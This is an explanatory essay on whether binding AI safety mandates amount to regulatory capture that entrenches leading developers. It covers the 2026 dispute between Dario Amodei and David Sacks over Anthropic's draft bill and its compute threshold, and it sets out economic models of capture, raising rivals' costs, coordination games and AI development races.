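# Regulatory capture and industry-wide AI safety mandates: do binding rules entrench the leading developers?

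## The dispute over industry-wide AI safety rules

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems have asked governments to impose safety rules on their whole industry. Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect those companies. In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued over this with David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now helps lead President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

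In September Amodei argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and called on governments to require the same of other leading companies. Sacks answered on 13 September in a post that Townhall reproduced in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence", so they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they did not, he added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

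On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines federal legislation. He wants the legislation to cover all frontier AI companies, as Terry noted in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Sacks replied the same day that the capture "could not be more obvious". He pointed to a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which would treat a model as "frontier" once its training used 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said the leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, so the threshold could cover much smaller companies.

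In November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety, critics were already warning that regulation would benefit only the biggest players. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* replied that not every safety rule amounts to capture. Since then, more company heads have become more open to oversight. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that oversees American broker-dealers, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The next Congress will face the question. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, and in an exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had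 weighed heavily on their choice.

### Terms

A safety mandate is a legal duty concerning AI safety that applies to every developer within its scope. Anthropic's draft bill contains several such mandates. For example, it would require covered developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

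Some mandates set a binding floor, a minimum standard that every covered firm must meet. For example, a law could bar companies from releasing any model that fails a given safety test. A duty to publish test results is weaker, because a company that publishes poor results still complies. Amodei made this distinction in June 2026, when he wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency" and treat frontier models like airplanes, with technical tests and a power to block release.

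A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That standard changes as the technology advances, but a statute needs a fixed threshold, so legislators use an amount of computing power instead, sometimes combined with a minimum revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

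An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run or modify it. A start-up can download such a model, fine-tune it (train it a little further on its own data) and sell the result without paying for the original training.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. People in the AI debate use the phrase for two different complaints. One is entrenching capture, which produces rules that keep competitors out. A standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that once controlled entry to the airline business. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier, as Erick Erickson notes in a Townhall column. He discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the column.

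Capture that weakens regulation produces rules too lax to restrain the regulated firms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) fears a similar outcome for the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Without government enforcement, he argues, they would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that established firms get from barriers to competitors rather than from better products. Anthropic would be entrenched if customers stayed with Claude because potential rivals could not afford legally required audits, but would only have a lead if they stayed because Claude writes better code.

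### One draft bill, opposite accusations

Anthropic's draft bill drew both complaints within days of its leak. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. The next day Sacks made the complaint about entrenching capture, writing that the bill in its current form would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

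Safety advocates found the same bill weak, for reasons set out in Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. Evaluators would need no licence and could be paid by the developer they were evaluating. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The bill could also stop states from passing stronger laws, as Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out.

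Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. thezvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

A rule can be expensive to comply with and still do little to restrain developers, so criticism from both sides does not show that a bill is a sensible compromise. If Bullock is right about the auditors, each covered firm would pay for an audit that does little for public safety. If Sacks is right about the threshold, some of those firms would pose no frontier risk. Raising the threshold would address Sacks's complaint but not Bullock's. Licensing the evaluators would address Bullock's, but it would probably make audits more expensive, which would hurt any small firm the bill still covers.

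### What the critics claim

The entrenchment objection bundles four claims. Each can hold while the others fail, so it helps to take them apart.

Critics claim that compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. Sacks argued that organisations with more resources could absorb the expense more easily, EconoTimes reports. This argument relies on the idea of a fixed compliance cost, which is about the same for a small firm as for a large one. If an annual audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% at a company with $20 million.

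The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it matters only if the small company has to buy the audit. Anthropic answers that the laws it has backed exempt smaller developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tie duties to annual revenue of $500 million or more, though Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this frees them from the burden. An exempt firm could still face costs through its customers. Baker Botts already advises companies that build, buy or depend on advanced AI tools to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their vendors, because such practices will probably shape future contracts.

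The second claim is that the leading firms shape the rules. This is true in the plain sense that Anthropic wrote a bill and took it to Congress. However, most regulated industries talk to legislators, and frontier developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily learn. The charge is more serious when a firm's influence makes the rules favour that firm. Karpf thinks it does. In his view, Amodei is asking the government to mandate the testing and auditing that Anthropic has already adopted. A company in that position would pay little extra to comply while its competitors would pay the full cost, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs.

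Critics also claim that the rules would shut out small developers and those who work with open-weight models. Sacks wrote that a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 10²⁵ operations "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", as quoted by the South Korean outlet OhmyNews in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Whether it would depends on how a statute treats someone who modifies a model that another company trained, and on whether a size test also applies. Even if the rules raise a firm's costs, it may pay them and stay in business.

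Finally, a rule entrenches the leading developers only if the advantage it gives them lasts, a condition critics tend to pass over quickly. A rule that delays a challenger by half a year and costs it little afterward is a setback for the challenger but does not entrench the leader. Townhall's column puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones and asserts that the gap "closes on its own unless Washington keeps it open", but it gives no evidence for this forecast.

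Capture and entrenchment can also occur separately. Legislators could carelessly write a law that ruins small firms even if no one lobbied them, and Anthropic could write every word of a law that binds only itself and companies of its size.

### What the defenders claim

The argument for industry-wide rules depends on two claims. The first is that a firm loses revenue, time or market position when it takes precautions that its competitors skip. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also says the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

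Outsiders cannot easily check such statements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a user of X who thinks that Anthropic missed its schedule and relabelled the delay as restraint. Sacks gives a different reason to doubt that caution puts a company at a commercial disadvantage. In the post that Townhall reproduced, he argued that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, and that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability.

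Amodei partly agrees. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful companies attract better recruits and competitors copy them, but he also says the commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real". The disagreement is therefore about how large the commercial penalty for caution is, and which precautions incur it. Fixing a model that ignores its users' instructions pleases customers, but holding back a finished model for three months to test for a rare catastrophe may not please any of them.

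The second claim is that only a rule binding all competitors removes the penalty. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* takes the related position that no single company should decide the pace of AI. Sacks offers two alternatives to such a rule. He would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, and he tells the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, to agree between themselves to go slower.

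The second suggestion is awkward because antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to restrain their output, and in the same post Sacks mocks the idea of suspending that law. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Sacks has a stronger argument about China, which he thinks is very unlikely to join a global agreement. An American statute does not directly govern what a laboratory in China trains, so even a perfect federal minimum standard would bind only some of the competitors.

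Amodei writes in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Defenders of industry-wide rules can read that phrase as removing the competitive penalty for slowing down, while critics can read the same phrase as protecting the leading company, which keeps its lead if everyone slows down together.

### Both sides can be right, and motives do not decide it

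Suppose two large developers would each spend three more months testing their models if the other did the same. A law requiring the extra testing gets both to do it, but it also applies to a company of thirty people, which closes as a result. Both the defenders who predicted the extra testing and the critics who predicted the closure were right.

Whether the law was worth having then depends on how much danger the tests averted, how much competition the small company would have supplied, and whether the drafters could have exempted that company without leaving a dangerous model untested. Sacks conceded in October that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted by 24/7 Wall St. Much of his dispute with Anthropic is therefore about which companies a rule should cover. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept both the safety and the competition concerns,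 writing that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary today but would not address the industry's market concentration.

Much of the public argument concerns motives. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in what the law requires of its competitors, but a self-interested motive does not show that a rule is bad. A sprinkler manufacturer may lobby for compulsory sprinklers in order to sell more of them, and the sprinklers will still make buildings less likely to burn down. Sacks thinks that the companies would gain commercially from slowing down, and he supports their doing it. Sincerity does not show that a rule is good, either. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says but still opposes his scheme.

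Critics have interests too. Steven Sinofsky, one of the objectors Platformer cited in 2023, was a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies. Knowing someone's motives helps a reader decide which claims to check most closely. A company's own estimate of what a rule would cost deserves some skepticism, as does its choice of threshold or evaluator.

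### What the evidence can settle

Economic theory can show when a uniform rule shifts business towards large firms, and when competitors would all take a precaution together that none would take alone. The practical answer for AI depends on how large each effect is, which theory cannot determine.

The history of other regulated industries shows that capture happens and how long its effects can last, but it is hard to choose the right comparison for AI. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. Critics cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted the entry of airlines. The two agencies regulated American aviation at the same time for two decades, so "regulate AI like aviation" could describe what either side expects.

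Lobbying records offer some evidence of who shapes the rules, because they show what a company asked for and sometimes what it spent. But a company can ask for a good law, and the records don't show the law's later effects. The text of a statute or bill shows whom a duty covers, but not how strictly an agency will enforce it or whether customers will impose the same duty on exempt suppliers.

The most direct test of the competitive penalty is how developers behave without a binding rule. Evidence that companies drop precautions when a rival pulls ahead would support the defenders, while evidence that they keep them would support Sacks. But there are only a handful of firms to study, and much of the information comes from the firms themselves. There is almost no evidence yet from AI on whether an advantage lasts, because the first American laws on frontier models are too new. Current arguments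 about whether safety mandates will entrench the leading developers therefore rely on theory and on other industries.

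## Economic theory: how a uniform rule can favour established firms

Economists traditionally saw regulation as the government stepping in on the public's behalf to correct a market failure, such as one railway serving a whole region. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued instead that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. In his account, the industry gives politicians votes, campaign money and other help, and in return gets to use the state's power to compel people. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but critics of AI safety mandates usually rely on some version of his argument.

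Stigler argued that a politically powerful industry would want rules rather than cash because cash attracts newcomers. If the government pays every oil refiner a subsidy, more people build refineries and each refiner's share shrinks. A limit on entry avoids this problem. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter, and he expected regulators to slow the growth of the new firms that did get in.

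### Why concentrated interests beat dispersed ones

Stigler argued that such rules cost everyone else more than they bring the industry, which makes it puzzling that voters tolerate them. His main example was the American quota on imported oil, which he said raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. That was roughly $25 for each of the country's 200 million or so people. Few voters would learn how the quota worked, find a candidate who opposed it and set aside every other issue on the ballot to get $25 back. Refiners organised because the quota was worth a fortune to each of them. Stigler reasoned that a politician who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded efforts to replace him.

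Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this logic to AI. Citing Stigler, he argues that restrictions on technology have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, so the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. The argument fits AI companies' customers well, because hardly any of them would write to Congress over a 2% price increase caused by a safety mandate.

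Stigler's theory fits the other losers less well. Venture capital firms and companies that release open-weight models are few, rich and well organised, and Stigler's work suggests that such opponents matter. He studied when American states began to license occupations, and found that states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had reason to resist, licensed veterinarians later. The benefits of AI safety are also dispersed, since avoiding a disaster helps millions of people a little in expectation. By the same reasoning, companies should find it easy to weaken a safety rule that burdens them, so the theory gives grounds to expect weakening capture as well as entrenching capture.

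Stigler's evidence was weaker than his famous sentence implies. He found that states in the early 1930s set lower weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more closely with railways, as his theory predicts. But he conceded that his results on occupational licensing were "not robust". A 2021 essay in ProMarket argues that the theory doesn't explain well why regulation begins, because industries have so often opposed new rules. Another ProMarket essay says that Stigler overclaims.

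### Regulators also need voters

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model and in doing so changed its conclusion. In the model, a regulator wants the largest possible majority. Higher profits win support from producers, but higher prices lose support among consumers. The regulator raises the price until one more dollar of profit would gain as much support as the matching price increase would lose. If consumers react to prices at all, this price is below the one a monopolist would choose. An industry therefore gets less from a regulator than it would from a perfectly organised private cartel.

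Peltzman also showed that a regulator may favour some producers at the expense of others. Stigler had already reported an example in the oil import quotas, which equalled 11.4% of the oil processed each day for the smallest refiners and 3.8% for the largest. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, so they have more influence in politics than in the market. The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's AI laws look like the kind of concession Peltzman's model predicts, although a legislator who cared only about the public might have written the same exemption.

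His model covers regulators who control prices and entry. A safety mandate usually controls neither directly, so his more detailed predictions may not apply to AI. One of them is that regulation should tilt towards consumers when demand is growing or costs are falling, because the regulator then has more to share out. If that held for AI, rapid growth would make regulation that protects only producers less likely.

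Peltzman later kept Stigler's insight but stated it less absolutely, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He pointed out that a rule can improve health or safety overall and still hurt competition, because large firms can more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe than small ones.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, expected companies to complain about expensive rules, but found that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would get rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave the laws a respectable public justification. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally,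 supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day.

Yandle also explained that regulators often choose simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and require fewer decisions that could turn out to be mistakes. He added that uniform rules have "a false ring of fairness". For example, regulators had required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. A regulator who wanted to avoid blame could likewise give every AI developer the same tests, whether or not the developer's models were dangerous.

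Yandle has since applied his theory to AI. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason, he discusses the May 2023 Senate testimony in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency to license AI systems. Yandle grants that Altman's motives may be altruistic, adding "who can know?", but thinks OpenAI could profit either way because it would help set the standards for everyone else.

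Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but it suggests that a rule's two groups of supporters are likely to disagree about enforcement first. Bootleggers want the bars closed on Sundays, but they do not want the police to stop people drinking. Similarly, an AI company that favoured a rule only for commercial reasons would want it to be costly for rivals and undemanding for itself.

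### When a firm gains from a rule that costs it money

The political theories explain how a firm might obtain a favourable rule, and *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when it would want one. In the paper's model, a dominant firm sets the price, and each of its many small rivals keeps increasing output as long as the price covers the cost of one more unit. If something raises the rivals' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more.

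The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. Salop and Scheffman's model gives the size of the price increase:

Price increase = rivals' cost increase ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × η)]

Here s is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and η measures how strongly rivals expand when it rises. The rivals' cost increase is the rise in their cost of producing one more unit.

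For example, a law might require developers to screen every request to their models for signs of a planned attack. If screening costs rivals an extra $1 per unit of service, the leader has 60% of the market, ε is 0.5 and η is 2, the price rises by about 62 cents. If screening costs the leader only 50 cents a unit, because it has already built the software, the leader gains about 12 cents a unit. If customers are more sensitive to price, so that ε is 2, the price rises by only 29 cents and the leader loses money on the same rule.

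The formula matters for AI because customers may be able to switch to a model that the law does not cover, such as a foreign one. The easier it is to switch, the less the leader can raise its price and the less it gains from burdening covered rivals.

Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than selling below cost to drive them out. It can be profitable at once, even if every rival survives, whereas selling below cost means losing money now in the hope of a monopoly later. They noted that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals "while being virtually costless" to the dominant firm. Karpf's worry that Anthropic wants the government to require tests it already performs follows the same reasoning.

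They also found that consumers do not always lose. If a strategy makes people want the product more, buyers may be better off even at a higher price. A safety rule could do this by making AI systems more trustworthy.

### When a fixed cost drives a rival out

The cost in the screening example grows with every request. A fixed compliance cost, such as an annual audit, does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives a firm no direct reason to raise its price. But it can make being in the market at all unprofitable.

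Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, analysed how a firm can gain from a rise in fixed costs that it also bears. A firm enters a market, or stays in it, only if its profit before fixed costs exceeds those costs, including the cost of compliance. If a new duty raises one rival's fixed costs above that profit, the rival leaves and the remaining firms earn more. A remaining firm gains overall if its extra profit exceeds its own new compliance cost. This can happen even if that compliance cost is as high as the rival's, or higher.

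An example shows how this works. The figures are invented but follow a standard textbook model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Each firm earns $90 million a year before fixed costs if the market has three firms, and $160 million if it has two. Each firm's fixed costs are $75 million a year, so with three firms in the market, each makes a net profit of $15 million.

- A duty costing $10 million a year leaves all three firms in business. Each now makes $5 million, so they all have reason to oppose the duty.
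- A duty costing $20 million would leave each of the three firms losing $5 million. One leaves, and the other two make $65 million each.

The two survivors are $50 million a year better off than they were before the $20 million duty, even though they pay all of it. They would still be better off with any duty below $70 million. So a firm that opposes a cheap rule could rationally support an expensive one. Hviid and Olczak warn governments that a company arguing against its own narrow interest may be hoping that some of its competitors will leave the market.

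Their result depends on the company being confident that another firm will leave the market. If three firms are identical, each has reason to fear that it will be the one to leave. A leading AI company with large reserves has less to fear, so the argument is more plausible for a rule that also covers much smaller firms. It is less plausible for a rule that covers only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and companies of similar size, because a duty of this kind would be too small to drive any of them out of the market.

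### A $20 million duty for a large and a small firm

To illustrate, suppose a safety mandate costs every covered developer $20 million a year. That takes 0.04% of revenue from a firm earning $50 billion and 20% from a firm earning $100 million, so the burden on the small firm is 500 times heavier relative to its revenue. The result changes if the cost rises with revenue or if the law exempts small firms:

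| Design of the duty (illustrative) | Cost to a firm earning $50 billion | Cost to a firm earning $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Flat cost of $20 million | $20 million (0.04%) | $20 million (20%) |
| Cost equal to 0.04% of revenue | $20 million (0.04%) | $40,000 (0.04%) |
| Flat cost of $20 million, with firms below $500 million exempt | $20 million (0.04%) | Nothing |

If the cost of compliance rises in line with revenue, the rule has little effect on which firm wins. If the small firm is exempt, the rule slightly favours it until its revenue reaches the coverage threshold. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes in $2 million more but has to pay $20 million for compliance. It might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger company for which that expense is trivial.

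Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a young firm can afford. A start-up that earns $100 million may have raised $2 billion from investors to train a frontier model, and five years of the duty would take only 5% of that. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that high training costs and low running costs already pushed the most advanced part of the market towards a few firms. A safety audit adds to this barrier, but the addition may be small for a company that can pay for frontier training.

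By contrast, for a company that spends $1 million adapting an open-weight model for accountants, a $20 million duty would be twenty times the cost of its product. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. A flat duty would do the most damage in that part of the market if the law applied there, and the case for frontier safety testing is also weakest there.

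### Audits, queues, waiting periods and liability

Two mandates can cost the same amount of money and affect competition differently, because some impose expense and others impose delay.

An audit mostly adds expense. Its effect on competition depends on whom the law covers and whether audits cost less for smaller or simpler models. Its public benefit depends on who controls the evidence. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) modelled a company that sells an AI system to a business customer and discloses exactly what the rules require. In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company takes no precautions. It falls to 37% when the customer cannot easily switch suppliers and nobody audits independently, to 27% when switching is easier, and to zero when strong independent audits are added. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism,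 and they could not study competition because the model has only one seller. Still, a fixed-cost audit that lacks independence could burden small firms with little benefit to the public.

An approval queue makes a company wait an uncertain length of time for the regulator's permission to release a model. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell would lose $60 million over a six-month wait, three times the cost of the audit in the earlier example. An established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits. Queues also come closest to the control over entry that Stigler described. He noted that American trucking firms filed more than 5,000 applications for new licences a year while the number of licensed carriers declined. If a regulator has the staff to review ten models a year and receives twenty applications, somebody has to decide which to review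 first, and companies will lobby over that decision.

A waiting period has a fixed length, so companies can plan for it. Its effect on the leader depends on who has to wait. Suppose the law requires a 90-day wait before release. The leading developer finishes a model on 1 January, and its closest follower finishes an equally capable one on 1 May.

If the law applies only to models more capable than anything already on the market, only the leader has to wait. The leader releases its model on 1 April and the follower releases on 1 May, so the leader's advantage shrinks from four months to one.

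If the law applies to every model that reaches this level of capability, the follower has to wait too. The leader still releases on 1 April, but the follower cannot release until 30 July. The gap is four months again, and customers get both models three months later than they otherwise would.

A rule that applies to each follower when it catches up therefore preserves the leader's position, as critics of coordinated slowdowns suspect. But a rule that applies only to the leader lets an equally capable model reach the public without the same 90 days of checks. This may be acceptable if the checks on the leader's model have already shown that such models are safe, but it is harder to defend if the danger depends on how each company trained and protected its own model.

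The example also assumes that the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's release. If the follower learns a lot from studying the leader's product, a later release slows the follower down as well, and the gap narrows by less than three months. And if the law restricts only releases, the leader can use the 90 days to train its next model.

Liability imposes no delay and little initial expense. A company pays if its product causes harm, and a product with more users can generally cause more harm, so the expected cost tends to rise with the size of the business. Liability therefore burdens small firms less than a flat audit requirement does. Burnat and Davidson also found that liability tied to actual harm encourages precautions even when regulators cannot detect what a company is doing. These arguments give some theoretical support to Sacks's preference for liability over an approval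 regime.

A small firm cannot pay for a large disaster. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, its expected damage is $10 million a year. A company worth $50 billion would bear all of that. A company with $100 million in assets could lose at most those assets, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. This would give it an advantage over larger competitors, because other people would carry most of its risk. The law could require it to buy insurance, but the premium would be at least $10 million a year if the insurer priced the risk correctly, and the small firm would again face a heavy cost.

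### How large the effects are in AI

These models show that a uniform safety rule can help established firms, and under what conditions, but they cannot show how large the effect is in AI. In the three-firm example, a duty of $10 million hurt every company and a duty of $20 million enriched two of them. Working out which case applies to a real bill requires figures that the theory does not supply: what firms of different sizes would pay to comply, how close the weakest firms are to leaving the market, and how much the others would earn if those firms left. Salop and Scheffman's formula requires one more such figure, which is how readily customers switch between AI models.

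The models also simplify the market in important ways. Salop and Scheffman assume one dominant firm and many small rivals, but the AI frontier has several large competing companies. A $20 million audit would barely affect competition between Anthropic and Google, but it could determine whether a much smaller company competes with either. Hviid and Olczak compare the market before and after a rival leaves, but don't consider how soon another might enter the market. If training or auditing became much cheaper within two years, a new firm could replace one that the rule had shut out, and the leaders' gain would be temporary.

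## Economic theory: why safety may need a rule that binds every competitor

Companies sometimes want a rule because it hurts their competitors, but they may also want one because they cannot afford a precaution that their competitors skip. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, explains this problem through ice hockey. It opens with a 1969 Newsweek report, published shortly after a stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the brain. Players went without helmets out of vanity, for fear of ridicule, or because they believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage.

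One player told the magazine that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but "I don't because the other guys don't", as quoted on the teaching site EconPort. He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. In secret ballots players almost always favoured such a rule, according to a column on Schelling in the Taipei Times (2005). A player who takes off his helmet gains a small edge over those who keep theirs on, but the edge disappears once everyone does the same, and they all risk a fractured skull.

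Helmet use in the National Hockey League rose from almost nil in the mid-1960s to nearly universal, and Wise and Scott modelled players as responding to their peers as well as to the league's mandate. However, Chong and Restrepo (2017) found that players forced to wear a visor played more riskily and so earned 0.19 more penalty minutes per game, against an average of 1.14. An AI company that had passed a compulsory test might likewise take more risks with whatever the test didn't cover.

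### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend three months testing a new model before releasing it. The figures below are illustrative profits for each developer.

| | Both test | One skips | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 each | 14 to the one that skips, 4 to the other | 7 each |
| Penalty of 5 for skipping | 10 each | 9 to the one that skips, 4 to the other | 2 each |

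Without a rule, each developer earns more by skipping testing, whatever its competitor does, so skipping is what economists call a dominant strategy. If the competitor tests, the developer earns 14 by skipping and 10 by testing. If the competitor skips, the developer earns 7 by skipping and 4 by testing. Both developers therefore skip and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested.

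A penalty of 5 for skipping tests reverses this incentive. Against a competitor that tests, skipping now earns 9 and testing earns 10. Against one that skips, skipping earns 2 and testing earns 4. Both developers therefore test, neither pays the penalty, and each earns 3 more than before the rule. This is the simplest version of the defenders' argument.

The penalty has to be large enough to deter developers from skipping testing, and they have to expect to pay it. If the regulator catches only half of those that skip, the fine has to be 10 for the expected penalty to be 5. With an expected penalty of 3.5, a developer would still skip if its competitor tested (10.5 against 10), but would test if its competitor skipped (4 against 3.5). One would test and earn 4, while the other would skip and earn 10.5.

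The table leaves out effects on the public, so the same numbers could describe a price war. If "test" meant "keep prices high", the two developers would still be trapped, but their customers would benefit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use price wars to make this point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Companies that want to escape competition have a case for government help if the competition harms other people, as it does when it leads them to release dangerous products, but not merely because they would all earn more under a rule.

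### A third developer outside the rule

Unlike a hockey league, which can bind all its teams, a national AI law cannot bind every developer. Suppose a third developer, in another country, never tests and reduces each of the other two developers' payoffs by 1, whatever they do. With the penalty of 5, both covered developers still test, and each earns 9, compared with 6 without the rule.

Suppose customers care a lot about speed, so the outsider takes 5 from a developer that tests and only 1 from a developer that skips. If both covered developers test, each earns 5. If only one tests, it loses 1, while the other earns 8 after paying the penalty. If both skip, each earns 1 after the penalty. Each developer again does better by skipping, whatever the other does. As a result, nobody tests, and the penalty leaves each covered developer with 5 less than it would earn without the rule.

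A penalty above 8 would get the two to test, but each would then earn 5, less than the 6 they would earn with no rule, so they would stop asking for a rule. The public might still want it, because two tested models and one untested model could be safer than three untested ones. But the untested model would also have more of the customers. Sacks's argument about China therefore depends on how easily customers can switch to a developer outside the law. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries might compete to attract them with weaker rules.

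### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

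A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, a team that cuts its precautions slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning but takes more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n), so:

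Probability of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

The probability of a disaster is zero if µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is at least e × n, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. A higher µ makes the race safer, while more teams or more enmity make it more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

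| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 60% to 20%. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

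In the model, disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. The second team knows how close it is, and the leader has to cut precautions to stay ahead. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a leader that is further ahead can be more careful. This doesn't mean that governments should keep safety tests secret, because the information in the model is about who is ahead. A law could require companies to publish what they do to prevent accidents without requiring them to reveal their progress.

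The result on the number of teams is awkward for defenders of safety mandates, since a leading company could cite it as a reason to keep competitors out. But in the same model, a binding rule could reduce risk more than mergers that left only two teams, and it would exclude no one. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety, so each wins with probability 1/n. If a rule made them all choose complete safety, each would still have the same chance of winning and the risk would fall to zero, provided that someone could enforce the rule.

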